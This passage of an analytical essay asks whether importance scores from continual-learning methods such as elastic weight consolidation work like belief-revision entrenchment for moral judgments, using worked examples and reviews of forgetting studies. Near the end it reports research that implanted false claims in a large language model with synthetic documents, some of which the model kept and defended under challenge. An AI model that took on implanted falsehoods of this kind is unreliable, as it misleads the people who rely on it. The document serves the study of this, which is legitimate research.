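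Every setting of the weights again has a penalty, so the cost of overturning is defined as before and the postulates still hold. If the reference inputs for the two-weight judge are the old cases (2, 1) and (2, −1), the output penalty is ½(4δ₁² + δ₂²), where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the weights. This is exactly the penalty of elastic weight consolidation, so the costs are the same too. In larger networks with this type of output, the two penalties differ because the output penalty includes the interactions between weights that the diagonal leaves out. In the example where harm and promise-breaking usually occurred together, the output penalty would give C and D their correct costs of 1.9 and 0.4.

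Penalising changes in outputs fits entrenchment more directly in two other ways. First, weight settings that give the same outputs on the reference inputs have the same penalty, so swapping two hidden units adds none. Second, overturning a judgment about a reference input always incurs a minimum penalty. If the judgment has a rating of m, training must change that output by at least m, so the penalty is at least λm² / (2n), where n is the number of reference inputs. This minimum holds however many weights the network has, and it doesn't depend on an approximation around the old weights.

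However, the protection depends heavily on which inputs are on the list. Suppose the judge starts at (1, 1) and the only reference input is (1, 1), an act that both harms and breaks a promise. C then has a penalty of 2, while A and B have none, because the network can lower one weight and raise the other by the same amount. With the old cases as reference inputs, A had the highest penalty of the three. Under learning without forgetting, the new task supplies the reference inputs, so we can't work out the ranking until we know what the network will learn next, whereas an AGM agent has her ordering before the new information arrives. If a model were trained further on legal documents, the penalty would protect its answers about legal documents, but it would protect its answers about torture only to the extent that both depend on the same weights.

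Engineers can also use an output penalty to rank cases by their content, which importance scores for weights do not allow. They can multiply the term for each reference input by a number that reflects how much the judgment matters. For example, suppose the judge's reference inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their terms are added instead of averaged. With equal multipliers, the penalty is 0.5 each for A and B, and 1 for C. Multiplying the term for harm by 10 raises the penalty for A to 5 and leaves B's at 0.5. It also raises C's to 1.8, although C is not among the reference inputs. This weighting is the nearest counterpart to Gärdenfors's idea that a belief's entrenchment should reflect its value, but engineers set the values by choosing the multipliers, and the network determines only the links between judgments.

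## Is a judgment held more firmly when the weights behind it matter more to past loss?

A moral judgment can be firm in at least three senses, and whether higher importance scores mean a firmer judgment, as in the earlier comparison of cruelty with tax evasion, depends on which sense is meant.

### Certitude, robustness and moral weight

The philosopher Michael Smith, in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009, first published in 2002), distinguished three ways in which judgments about what is good or right can vary. Lenman's reply, *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement* (2003), summarises them. Certitude is how confident a person is in the judgment, and robustness is how stable that confidence is given new information. Smith called the third feature "importance", meaning how desirable the person takes one thing to be compared with another. It is called moral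 weight here, to avoid confusion with importance scores, and covers how much the person judges to be at stake.

Certitude, robustness and moral weight don't always go together in ordinary moral judgments. Vera, a doctor, is practically certain that it is wrong to read a colleague's private messages out of curiosity, and she can't imagine what would change her mind, but she regards a single lapse as minor. She is 95 percent sure that her hospital did a patient a serious wrong by dropping him from a drug trial, but she is relying on one colleague's account, and five minutes with the patient's file could reverse her view. She also thinks it about 60 percent likely that eating meat is a grave wrong. If it is, the stakes are enormous, and after she has spent twenty years reading the arguments, new ones hardly move her in either direction. She is most certain of her judgment about the messages,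 while the one about meat has the most moral weight. Her judgment about the trial is the least robust, although she is much surer of it than of the one about meat.

Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, described certitude as how things stand at one time and robustness as what would happen over time. He also gave a case in which moral weight and certitude favor different choices. Someone may think pleasure is a greater good than knowledge but be much less sure that pleasure is a good at all. It can then make sense to choose knowledge.

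Smith used the three features to argue against non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are attitudes like desires rather than beliefs. As *Attitudinal Ambivalence* restates the argument, such attitudes vary only in strength and in stability over time, so they have too little structure to account for all three features. If an attitude's strength represents moral weight, it has no other property that could represent certitude.

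Lenman replied that a non-cognitivist can find more structure in a moral judgment. Suppose judging it right to keep a promise means wanting to keep it because one believes that a cleverer and fully informed version of oneself would want that. Certitude is then one's confidence in this belief, and moral weight is how strongly the improved self would want the promise kept. Ridge gave a similar answer, using an ideal adviser whose qualities depend on the speaker's own attitudes. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* draws instead on what Spinoza called vacillation, being moved by two contrary emotions at once.

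Smith's argument applies even more simply to importance scores. A method gives each weight one number, which can't record three quantities that vary independently. Lenman's and Ridge's replies to Smith don't solve this problem, because both add a belief with its own content, and an importance score has no content.

Philosophers and psychologists have other notions of firmness. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave a special place in moral reasoning to considered judgments, which exclude those people make hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Certitude is therefore necessary for a considered judgment but not sufficient, and Rawls allowed that even these judgments may have to give way to a better set of principles. The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues measure moral conviction by asking people how far their position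 on an issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. They treat this as distinct from how certain or extreme the position is. For example, a person can be sure that the speed limit should be higher without regarding it as a moral question.

### Ten tosses and a thousand

The closest match for the Fisher information is robustness. Suppose Ben tosses a coin 10 times and gets 5 heads, while Clara tosses another coin 1,000 times and gets 500. Both now give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. Then each of them sees ten heads in a row. Someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should expect heads with a probability of

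(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

so Ben moves to 16/22, or 73 percent, and Clara to 511/1,012, or 50.5 percent. Before the ten heads they were equally confident about the next toss, but Clara's confidence was far more robust.

Fisher information measures this difference. Suppose a network has a single weight z and gives heads a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At even odds, each toss adds 0.25 to the Fisher information, so Ben's 10 tosses give 2.5 and Clara's 1,000 give 250. In their derivation, Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Fisher information as the precision (the inverse of the variance) of a bell curve over a weight's possible values. Clara's curve is therefore a tenth as wide as Ben's, and new data move her estimate less.

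The match is weaker in elastic weight consolidation itself, because its importance score, as van de Ven writes it out, averages over the old cases instead of summing them. If Ben and Clara each train a network on their own coin, both weights get a score of 0.25. The penalty reflects the hundredfold difference in evidence only if the engineers also make λ a hundred times larger for Clara's network, and they usually tune λ for accuracy instead. The scores themselves reflect the difference if one network learns from all 1,010 tosses and has a separate weight for each coin. They are then about 0.0025 for Ben's coin and 0.25 for Clara's.

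Even then, the score reflects the number of cases rather than the amount of independent evidence. Suppose Ben copies his ten results a hundred times and adds the copies to the training data. His weight now scores as high as Clara's, although he has learned nothing new about the coin. The derivation assumes that the cases are independent, but internet text is very repetitive, so a moral opinion that many pages copy from one another would look more robust than its evidence warrants.

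Ridge's definition of robustness also includes resistance to further deliberation. Vera's view on meat has survived many arguments, and a new argument need not contain any new data. Posterior precision depends only on the data a model has seen, so it doesn't capture this resistance.

### Why confident judgments can get low scores

Robustness and certitude are different, so a measure of robustness need not track certitude. The Fisher information can even fall as certitude rises.

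Suppose the same one-weight network now predicts whether some kind of act is wrong, with p the probability of "wrong". The score is then p(1 − p). Moving z to 0 lowers p to 1/2, where the network stops classifying the act as wrong. The table gives the penalty for this move when λ = 1. The last column gives the actual increase in expected log-loss on the old cases, assuming their labels occur in the proportions the network predicts.

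| z | Probability of "wrong" | Fisher score | Penalty for moving to even odds | True rise in expected log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.098 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.210 | 0.328 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.203 | 0.502 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.083 | 0.653 |

The score at z = 5 is a thirtieth of the score at z = 1. As the network grows more confident, the penalty for overturning its judgment rises at first, because the network has further to move, and peaks at about 0.22 when the probability is 92 percent. Above that, the penalty falls. At z = 5 it is lower than at z = 1 and about an eighth of the true rise in loss.

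The two-weight judge in the previous section did not have this problem, because its scores depended only on the inputs. When a network outputs probabilities, the score also depends on how confident the network already is.

The quadratic approximation fails here because it uses the curvature at a single point. At z = 5 the old loss is nearly flat, since small changes in z hardly affect a probability of 99.3 percent. As z falls towards 0, the curvature grows to 0.25, about 38 times its starting value, but the penalty keeps using the starting value. The true loss is also lopsided. Raising z from 5 to 10 increases it by only 0.027, while lowering z to 0 increases it by 0.653. The quadratic penalty is 0.083 for both moves. A low precision for z correctly reflects that the old cases barely distinguish between 99 and 99.99 percent confidence, but those cases also strongly exclude even odds, and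 a symmetrical bell curve can't represent both facts.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes the same flattening in classifiers whose confidence determines how many possible answers they should report. Once confidence is high enough, a case far from the boundary between two answers gets practically the same probability as a case ten times as far away.

Suppose engineers train two copies of the network, one starting at z = 1 and the other at z = 5, on new data that label every such act "not wrong", with λ at 1. The first copy's probability for "wrong" falls from 73 percent to 33 percent, and the second's falls from 99.3 percent to 5 percent. If the engineers could use the true old loss instead of the penalty, the first would end at 37 percent and the second at 50 percent, so the more confident judgment would survive better.

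The score also does not distinguish a network with conflicting weights from one with no view. In the first, one weight contributes 5 towards "wrong" and another contributes 5 against it, which resembles the vacillation that Spinoza described. In the second, both weights contribute nothing. Both networks are at even odds, and if the inputs are the same, all four weights have a score of 0.25.

### Attempts to repair the score

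Several papers from 2026 report that this happens in practice. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, analysed the last layer of an image classifier, using the common shortcut of computing the Fisher information from the labels in the data. The score of the weights that feed a given class contains the factor (p − y)², where p is the probability of that class and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. When the network is confident and correct, this factor is close to zero for every class. With the shortcut, the score falls even faster as confidence grows than it does in the table above. If all the old cases have the label "wrong", the one-weight network gets a score of 0.072 at z = 1 and 0.000045 at z = 5.

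Liu and Chang's repair, logits reversal, changes the sign of the network's raw outputs while the scores are being computed. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient, so the weights behind it get high scores. They tested this on a subset of the ImageNet photographs, where the network learned 50 kinds of object and then 50 more in ten batches of five. Its final accuracy was 58.9 percent with the repair, against 5.8 percent with ordinary elastic weight consolidation and 13.7 percent with memory-aware synapses. In another test, a model that handles images and text learned four tasks in a row. Its accuracy on a task about pairs of photographs fell from 73 to 52 percent with ordinary elastic weight consolidation, but only to 67 percent with the repair.

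Gains this large probably have more than one cause. Liu and Chang built on PyCIL, one of the two toolkits in which van de Ven found the batched shortcut, so part of the improvement on ImageNet may come from replacing an especially poor set of scores.

In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, Lim and See (2026) computed importance scores for a network that predicts how batteries wear out. When they did this after training, nearly all the scores were close to zero, and the penalty was about a ten-thousandth of the loss on the data. They computed the scores at the tenth pass through the data instead, while the gradients were still sizeable. But the scores were squared gradients of the loss, which shrink along with the network's errors. For a network that predicts a quantity, the exact Fisher information depends on how sensitive the prediction is to each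 weight, not on how wrong it is, so it would not have vanished. A score that depends on the remaining errors partly measures what the network has yet to learn, which makes it a poor guide to what the network is committed to.

Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, gives a more general diagnosis. The gradient for each old case combines how the output depends on the weights with how the loss depends on the output. Squaring the gradient multiplies each case's contribution by the squared size of the second part, which is small for cases the network handles well. Wiest points out that this makes sense if the aim is to keep each case's loss from changing, since a small change in the output hardly affects the loss when the answer is confident. But the network can still later forget a case whose loss is low today.

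Wiest's repair divides each case's contribution by that squared size, so it penalises shifts in the output that would change the loss, even if the loss changes slowly at first. A small added constant prevents division by zero when a case has no error, but it also means that cases the network fits almost perfectly still lose some protection. On the image benchmark ImageNet-R, removing the weighting raised accuracy over elastic weight consolidation by 2.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). Wiest had chosen the settings on separate validation data. Liu and Chang used a different benchmark, but Wiest's smaller figure is probably a better guide to the effect of the weighting alone.

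The one-weight network shows how confidence affects the penalty in each version. The last column divides the penalty for moving from z = 5 to even odds by the penalty for moving there from z = 1, so λ cancels out. For the true loss, this ratio is 5.9.

| Version of the score | Score at z = 1 | Score at z = 5 | Penalty from z = 5 relative to z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Fisher information | 0.197 | 0.0066 | 0.85 |
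| Data labels, all "wrong" | 0.072 | 0.000045 | 0.015 |
| Liu and Chang's reversal | 0.53 | 0.99 | 46 |
| Wiest's division, without the constant | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Memory-aware synapses on the raw output | 2 | 10 | 125 |

Both repairs restore the order, so that overturning the more confident judgment incurs a larger penalty, but they exaggerate the difference. Wiest's score is the same at every level of confidence, and the penalty grows only because the weight has to move further. All the versions measure sensitivity rather than confidence itself, and sensitivity can rise or fall as confidence increases, depending on which quantity's sensitivity the engineers choose to measure.

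Memory-aware synapses avoids the vanishing scores because it uses raw outputs, which have no upper limit. Liu and Chang object that it protects too much. If the network gives some irrelevant class a large negative output, the weights behind that output get high scores, although the class would have had almost no probability anyway. This protection may well be wasted in image recognition, but that is less clear for moral judgments, because firmly ruling an option out is also a commitment. A network that gives "acceptable" a large negative output for torture would lose some of that commitment if later training brought the output close to zero, even if "wrong" remained the most likely answer.

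### Moral weight and the frequency of cases

Engineers can fix the defect when a confident judgment gets a low score. The scores also have no connection with moral importance, which is harder to fix because it results from averaging over the old cases. Any case that doesn't involve a weight contributes zero to that weight's score.

Suppose one weight in a language model controls whether it ends list items with a full stop, and another controls whether it condemns torture. The model is 90 percent confident in both judgments, but the formatting choice arises in every old case and torture in only one in 1,000. Each relevant case contributes 0.09 to a weight's importance score, which is averaged over all old cases, so the scores are 0.09 for formatting and 0.00009 for torture. Overturning the formatting choice would also raise the average loss on those cases 1,000 times as much as overturning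 the condemnation of torture.

Confidence can widen the gap further. If the model only slightly prefers the full stop, at 60 percent, and is 99.3 percent sure that torture is wrong, the penalty for overturning the formatting habit becomes 0.02 and the penalty for overturning the prohibition becomes 0.00008, more than 200 times smaller. In a real network the two would share many weights, so the prohibition might get some accidental protection.

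Sampling adds another risk when engineers save time by computing the scores on only 500 old cases, as van de Ven recommended. A random sample of 500 has a 61 percent chance of missing a type of case that occurs once in 1,000. A weight used only for the prohibition would then get a score of zero, and later training could change it freely.

Aryal (2026), in *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?*, observes that the three methods treat noisy scores as exact, although these scores are their "entire account of what should be preserved". He tested a standard statistical remedy, which moves every score a fixed fraction of the way towards the average. For the two scores discussed above, moving each a quarter of the way would reduce the ratio between them from 1,000 to about 7. On a sequence of 20 scrambled-digit tasks, the remedy raised the accuracy of elastic weight consolidation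 by 19.6 points when the scores came from only 10 cases. The gain disappeared with 1,000 cases, so the remedy had worked by reducing noise. It would help rare judgments only by making the scores more equal, and would help a rare formatting habit as much as a rare prohibition.

Weighting by frequency is reasonable for coins. A judgment tested by thousands of cases, as Clara's estimate was, has had thousands of chances to fail, so it should be more robust. But a moral judgment may come up rarely because hardly anyone disputes it. People ask for advice about white lies far more often than about whether they may torture someone, yet they don't consider the answer about torture less certain.

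Engineers can add moral weight from outside by making mistakes about torture count for more in the old loss. Whether the importance scores reflect this depends on how they are calculated. If the engineers multiply the loss on those cases by 10, a score computed from the squared gradients of that loss rises by a factor of 100. The exact Fisher information for a given set of network weights doesn't change, because it is calculated from the network's probabilities rather than the loss. To change it, the engineers would also have to give those cases more weight in the average over cases.

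The penalty for overturning a judgment does follow moral weight if the two-weight judge outputs a rating of how bad an act is. Bringing a rating of 10 down to zero then incurs 100 times the penalty of bringing a rating of 1 down to zero through the same weights. The importance scores are identical for both ratings, but the total penalty protects the graver judgment more. However, a single rating can't represent certitude separately from severity. A rating of 3 could mean that an act is certainly quite bad or that it is possibly terrible, which is the difficulty Smith raised for strength of desire. A network with separate outputs for confidence and severity could distinguish the two, but the frequency of the cases would still affect how well the penalty protects each output.

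Lenman noticed that moral weight has two parts. Someone may think that bodily pleasures deserve only moderate desire, and also think it very important that her desire for them stay moderate. Engineers may similarly want a model to treat rudeness as a slight wrong and care a great deal that it continues to do so. High importance scores could hold that mild rating firmly in place. So a strongly protected judgment may be that very little is at stake, and we can't tell from the score whether a judgment concerns something grave.

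### Causes of resistance and reasons for it

Smith distinguished a person's confidence in a moral judgment from her justification for it. Similarly, a judgment can resist change because of how it came about or because there are good reasons to keep it.

Synaptic intelligence shows the difference most clearly, because its scores come from the course of training. Suppose three one-weight networks differ only in where they start. They learn from the same data and all end at z = 5, which gives "wrong" a probability of 99.3 percent. With exact gradients, and without the small constant in the formula, their scores are as follows.

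| Starting point | Probability of "wrong" at the start | Score | Penalty for moving to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −5 | 0.7% | 0.049 | 1.23 |
| z = 0 | 50% | 0.026 | 0.65 |
| z = 4 | 98.2% | 0.0047 | 0.12 |

The network that started out nearly certain of the opposite answer has a score about ten times that of the one that started out almost right. All three networks now give the same answer with the same confidence, and the same data support it. The judgment is just harder to change in the network that reversed its answer, because that network's weight crossed the steep part of the loss during training.

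For the network that started at even odds, the penalty equals the true rise in loss, because synaptic intelligence fits its quadratic penalty to the actual training run. Liu and Chang list the method among those that suffer from vanishing gradients, but in this idealised form, whether it does depends on the starting point. In practice, Benzing found that gradient noise makes up most of the score, so the score is even further from being a record of justification.

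People reasonably trust methods that have worked for them, so a defender might count past success in reducing the loss as a reason for the judgment. That reason would apply equally to all three networks, because they now have the same record on the old cases. Moreover, a fall in the loss counts as success only relative to the labels in the data. If the people who supplied the labels were prejudiced, frightened or paid to give a certain answer, Rawls would set their judgments aside, but the scores would be the same.

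Papakonstantinou and Lagnado (2025) offer a better defence in *Cognitive coherence and resource rationality*. They argue that people who resist changing their beliefs are often rational, because beliefs form networks and changing one requires changing others. On their account, resistance balances coherence, accuracy and computational effort, and people tend to adjust peripheral beliefs before central ones. If so, people resist changing a belief partly because much else depends on it, and that dependence also gives them a reason to resist. The same might hold for a weight that many of a network's outputs depend on.

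This defence supports caution about large changes, but it doesn't make the protected judgment more likely to be right. An agent with limited time may sensibly postpone a revision that would disturb everything else she believes, even while admitting that the evidence is against her. Shared weights also differ from connected beliefs. As the earlier example of torture and grammar showed, two outputs can depend on the same weight without either being a reason to accept the other.

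The strongest support for the analogy comes from Gärdenfors, who based entrenchment on a belief's usefulness in inquiry and deliberation. Importance scores can't fairly be faulted for measuring usefulness, since entrenchment rests on it too. Even the weighting by frequency makes some sense, because a law that applies to many cases is more useful than one that applies to few.

This gives some support to the claim that the scores work like entrenchment, since a weight that much of the network's past performance depends on has been useful in a plain sense. But Gärdenfors meant the usefulness of a sentence relative to the agent's own questions. The scores measure a weight's usefulness only for the old tasks, which engineers chose. They also stay fixed once the old training ends, whereas a scientist who turns to a new field can ask which of her beliefs will help her there.

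A commitment can also be useful in deliberation in ways that don't reduce a loss. A prohibition on torture is useful in large part because it keeps certain options from being considered at all. Those occasions leave no case in the training data, so the loss reflects the prohibition only when a case tests it.

The appeal to Gärdenfors gives much less support to the claim that a higher score means a firmer moral judgment, because usefulness is different from certitude, robustness or moral weight. Most people rely nearly every day on the judgment that they should keep their appointments, and hardly ever on the judgment that genocide is wrong. Yet few would say they hold the judgment about appointments more firmly.

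## Do importance scores predict what survives later training?

If importance scores work like an entrenchment ordering, they should predict, before further training begins, which parts of a network's behaviour will last. Researchers have tested this mostly on games, digits and simple facts, and hardly at all on moral judgments.

### Adding noise to a trained agent

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the scores without a second task. They trained an agent on a single Atari game, Breakout, and then added random noise to its weights while it played. They drew new noise at every time step and ran ten full games for each measurement. One kind of noise disturbed all the weights equally. Another was scaled according to the inverse of the Fisher information, so that weights with high scores hardly moved and weights with low scores moved a lot, much as elastic weight consolidation would allow. A third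 kind disturbed the weights only in directions that, according to the Fisher information, do not affect the output.

The agent played better under the inverse-Fisher noise than under the uniform noise, and the same happened with other games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the scores are a good estimate of how much each weight matters. But the third kind of noise, which should have done no harm, did as much harm as the inverse-Fisher noise. This suggested to them that they were "over-confident about certain parameters being unimportant."

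They added that the method's main limitation was probably that it underestimates parameter uncertainty. This wording is puzzling because a low score in their derivation means a wide bell curve, and so high uncertainty about the weight's value. If a low-scoring weight turns out to matter, its curve was too wide, and the method overestimated the uncertainty.

The second and third kinds of noise may have been nearly the same, which would explain why they did equal harm. Suppose one weight in ten has a score of 1, the rest have 0, and the experimenter adds 0.01 to every score to keep the inverse finite. The inverse-Fisher noise then has a variance of about 1 on each high-scoring weight and 100 on each of the others, so 99.9 percent of the total variance falls on weights with a score of zero. If the Breakout agent's scores were spread in a similar way, nearly all the harm came through weights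 scored as unimportant. A low score was therefore poor evidence that a weight didn't matter, although a high score was good evidence that it did. An entrenchment ordering also has to identify the least entrenched commitments correctly, because the agent gives those up first.

### Facts in a knowledge graph

Jhajj and Lin's *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning* applies the method to explicit facts, which are closer to the sentences of belief revision than Atari scores are. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "Paris, capital of, France". The model gives every entity and relation a list of 50 numbers, and training adjusts these numbers until the list for "Paris" plus the list for "capital of" comes close to the list for "France". The dataset had 272,115 training facts about 14,505 entities, with 237 kinds of relation.

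Jhajj and Lin divided the relations into four groups and trained the model on one group after another. They tested it by having it rank the possible answers to questions such as "Paris is the capital of what?" It scored 1 if the right answer came first, one half if it came second, and so on. They measured forgetting as the drop in a group's average score from the end of training on that group to the end of all training. Over five runs with different random seeds, elastic weight consolidation reduced forgetting from 12.62 to 6.85 percentage points.

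In this design, the numbers for a relation are used only for facts with that relation, so training on later groups doesn't change them. Almost all the forgetting must therefore come from changes to the numbers for entities, which every group shares. For example, the model can lose a fact about Paris because it has learned an unrelated fact about Paris.

When Jhajj and Lin instead divided the facts at random, so that most relations appeared in every group, plain training caused only 2.81 points of forgetting. Adding the penalty raised forgetting to 5.08 points, presumably because it limited changes that would have suited both old and new facts. In the AGM theory, an agent who learns something consistent with her beliefs gives up nothing, so she doesn't need to consult her ordering. The penalty, by contrast, applies to every change to an important weight, whether or not the new facts conflict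 with the old ones.

The averages don't show whether the facts that survived were the ones that depended on weights with high importance scores. Jhajj and Lin also didn't test a penalty that protects all weights equally, the comparison that made the scrambled-digit experiment informative, so some of the benefit may have come simply from limiting how much the weights changed.

### When the network has to tell old from new

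The penalty did much less for a network that sorts questions by the kind of reasoning they need. In *Universe Routing*, Wang (2026) trained a language model with 465 million weights to recognise, for example, whether a question about a coin calls for frequentist or Bayesian statistics. The model learned five such categories and then trained on two more. Plain training caused 86.84 percent forgetting of the old categories, and elastic weight consolidation reduced this only to 75 percent. Mixing 29 of the old examples into the new training eliminated the forgetting.

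The test was small. Wang's percentages match 9 correct answers out of 76 old questions after plain training, 18 with the penalty, and 75 with the old examples mixed in. On the new categories, the model got 32 of 33 questions right with or without the penalty, so a stronger penalty might have preserved more of the old answers with little loss on the new ones, although Wang reports careful tuning. Reusing old examples, which researchers call replay, is not always the better method. With 500 stored facts per group, it did not reduce forgetting in the knowledge graph.

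Wang blames the diagonal approximation for the failure. The kind of task probably matters more, judging by an experiment in van de Ven and Tolias's *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019). They trained networks on handwritten digits two at a time, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and tested them in three ways. In the easiest test, the network is given the pair an image comes from and only has to choose between the two digits. In the second, it isn't given the pair, but only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In the hardest, called class-incremental learning, it has to identify the digit itself.

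| Method | Told the pair | First or second of an unknown pair | Name the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |

A network that recognises only the last pair scores about 20 percent, and on the hardest test the importance penalties did no better. Replay worked even though it used imitations of the old images, which a second network had learned to produce.

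One possible reason is that the output units for 8 and 9 are inactive while the network learns 0 and 1, so the weights that feed only those units get a score of zero. Suppose the network's raw outputs for an image of a 0 are 5 for "0" and 0 for "1", which makes "0" 99.3 percent likely. Later training on 8s and 9s can raise the output for "8" to 10 on every image without any penalty. The output for "0" is still 5 higher than the output for "1", but the probability of "0" falls to 0.7 percent and the network classifies the image as an 8.

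In this example, the penalty preserved the network's ability to tell a 0 from a 1, but the old data never trained it to tell a 0 from an 8. A moral classifier could fail in the same way. If it first learns to sort acts into "wrong" and "permissible" and later learns the label "rude", it may start calling theft rude while still rating "wrong" far above "permissible" for it.

Easier tests can hide such failures. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) argues that weaknesses in the standard benchmarks hid failures of Bayesian methods for continual learning. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in, so learning in sequence is a fair test of an approximation to it. But Farquhar considers the scrambled-digit tasks that made elastic weight consolidation well known unrealistically different from one another.

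### Which measurements predict forgetting?

How much a network forgets also depends on what it learns next. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on two tasks in a row, then reset some layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the lost accuracy, while resetting the same number of early layers restored far less. Both elastic weight consolidation and replay worked mainly by keeping the later layers stable.

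Ramasesh and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst when the old and new tasks were moderately similar. They explained this with a simplified network in which only the last layer changes during the second task. Each training step then changes the output for an old case x by

−(step size) · Σ over new cases x' of Θ(x, x') · (slope of the loss at x')

where Θ(x, x') is the overlap between the features that the network detects in the two cases. If the cases have no features in common, the overlap is zero and the old output stays as it was. If the new task is the same as the old one, the network already does well on it and has little to change. In between, the new lesson reaches the old case and disagrees with it.

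An importance score can't include this overlap, because the method computes the score before anyone knows the new task. That alone doesn't undermine the analogy, since an entrenchment ordering doesn't contain the new information either, and the result of a revision depends on both the ordering and the new information. But in this model, the formula doesn't use the old task's importance scores at all. The overlap has the same form as xᵀF⁻¹y, the link between two judgments in the two-weight judge, but without the Fisher information.

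Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how well several measurements predict forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one, and recorded how much it forgot about clothing. They repeated this with different training methods and settings, and checked how well a quadratic function of each measurement fitted the amount of forgetting.

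| Measurement | Share of the variation in forgetting that it explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of new outputs from old, on the new task | 0.96 |
| The same divergence in the reverse direction | 0.93 |
| Total variation between old and new outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared change in the weights, times Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Largest stretch in the weight changes (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between old and new outputs | 0.56 |
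| Sum of absolute changes in the weights | 0.34 |

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's old probability to its new one, averaged over the old network's answers. It becomes large when the new network gives almost no probability to an answer that the old one gave a substantial probability. If an answer's probability rises from 10 to 20 percent, the divergence is 0.04, but if it falls from 10 to 0.01 percent, the divergence is 0.60. The Euclidean distance is almost the same in both cases.

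Weighting the changes by the Fisher information predicted forgetting better than adding up the raw changes (0.58 against 0.34), so the scores carry some information about what the network will forget. But the spectral norm did equally well without using the old task. Some large changes in the weights caused no forgetting, and some small ones caused a lot. The choice of measure mattered more than whether it applied to weights or outputs, and the Euclidean distance between outputs did slightly worse than the Fisher-weighted change.

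An importance penalty might still protect the old task, even if the Fisher-weighted change is a mediocre predictor of forgetting without one, because a penalty changes the course of training. Shenfeld and colleagues measured that change only after training that wasn't designed to keep it small. Their figures also come from one small network and measure total forgetting, not which answers are lost first. In language models, the KL divergence explained a smaller share, 0.71.

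Shenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and receives a reward for correct ones, causes less forgetting than supervised training on answers that someone else supplies. They found this difference on mathematics, science questions, software tool use and a robot task, when comparing the methods at the same level of success on the new task. Both methods started from the same network and therefore the same importance scores, so the scores alone cannot have determined what the network would lose.

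A defender of the analogy could reply that the two kinds of training teach different things. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network for naming any even digit when shown a 4, whereas the answers supplied in supervised training also prescribed how often to name each one. That is more demanding to learn, so it can be expected to displace more. The rest of the experiment supports this reply. When Shenfeld and colleagues supplied the correct answers closest to the network's existing outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

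### How deeply does a model hold an implanted fact?

None of these studies measures firmness separately from survival. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests that could. They implanted 24 false claims in a 70-billion-parameter language model and tested how closely those claims resembled the model's ordinary knowledge. They used three methods to implant them: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true.

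They first tested generality. A model that accepts that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature in code for a smart oven and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They then tested robustness. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it look for errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones, and checked whether these classified the implanted claim as true.

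Direct edits did badly throughout. Prompted models used the claim in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on documents usually used the claim and kept it when challenged, and sometimes tried to persuade the opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference, although Slocum and colleagues tested this on only six claims, in another model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) explores a method between the prompting and single-claim training in *Believe It or Not*, training a model on documents paired with facts in its prompt. That model held prompted facts more firmly than an ordinary model does, but still gave them up under repeated challenge.

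Slocum and colleagues sorted claims by their initial plausibility and found that training on documents worked much better for some than for others. It worked well for a claim that a golfer had turned down a rival tour and for most subtle technical falsehoods, but much less well for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This is their most useful result for a comparison with entrenchment, because the same kind and amount of training overturned some of the model's original answers more fully than others. It gives a rough ordering of those answers by resistance, obtained without importance scores. To test whether the scores would have predicted that ordering, one could compute the importance-weighted penalty for overturning each of the 24 original answers in the model before this training, then compare the two rankings. This test would not require implanting a moral belief.

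The tests also show that a claim can be firmly held by one measure and not by another. A model trained on the gravity claim applied the false law when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. In a stricter version of the internal test, classifiers could still pick out most implanted falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues caution that a model can represent a claim differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief, such as the odd style of synthetic documents.

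Robustness in these tests is close to what Smith and Ridge meant, but it differs from resistance to later training. The weights don't change during a debate, so a model could defend a judgment skilfully and still lose it after brief training on the opposite answer. Slocum and colleagues studied only factual claims and list normative beliefs among the topics they left out.

### Penalties that protect safe behaviour

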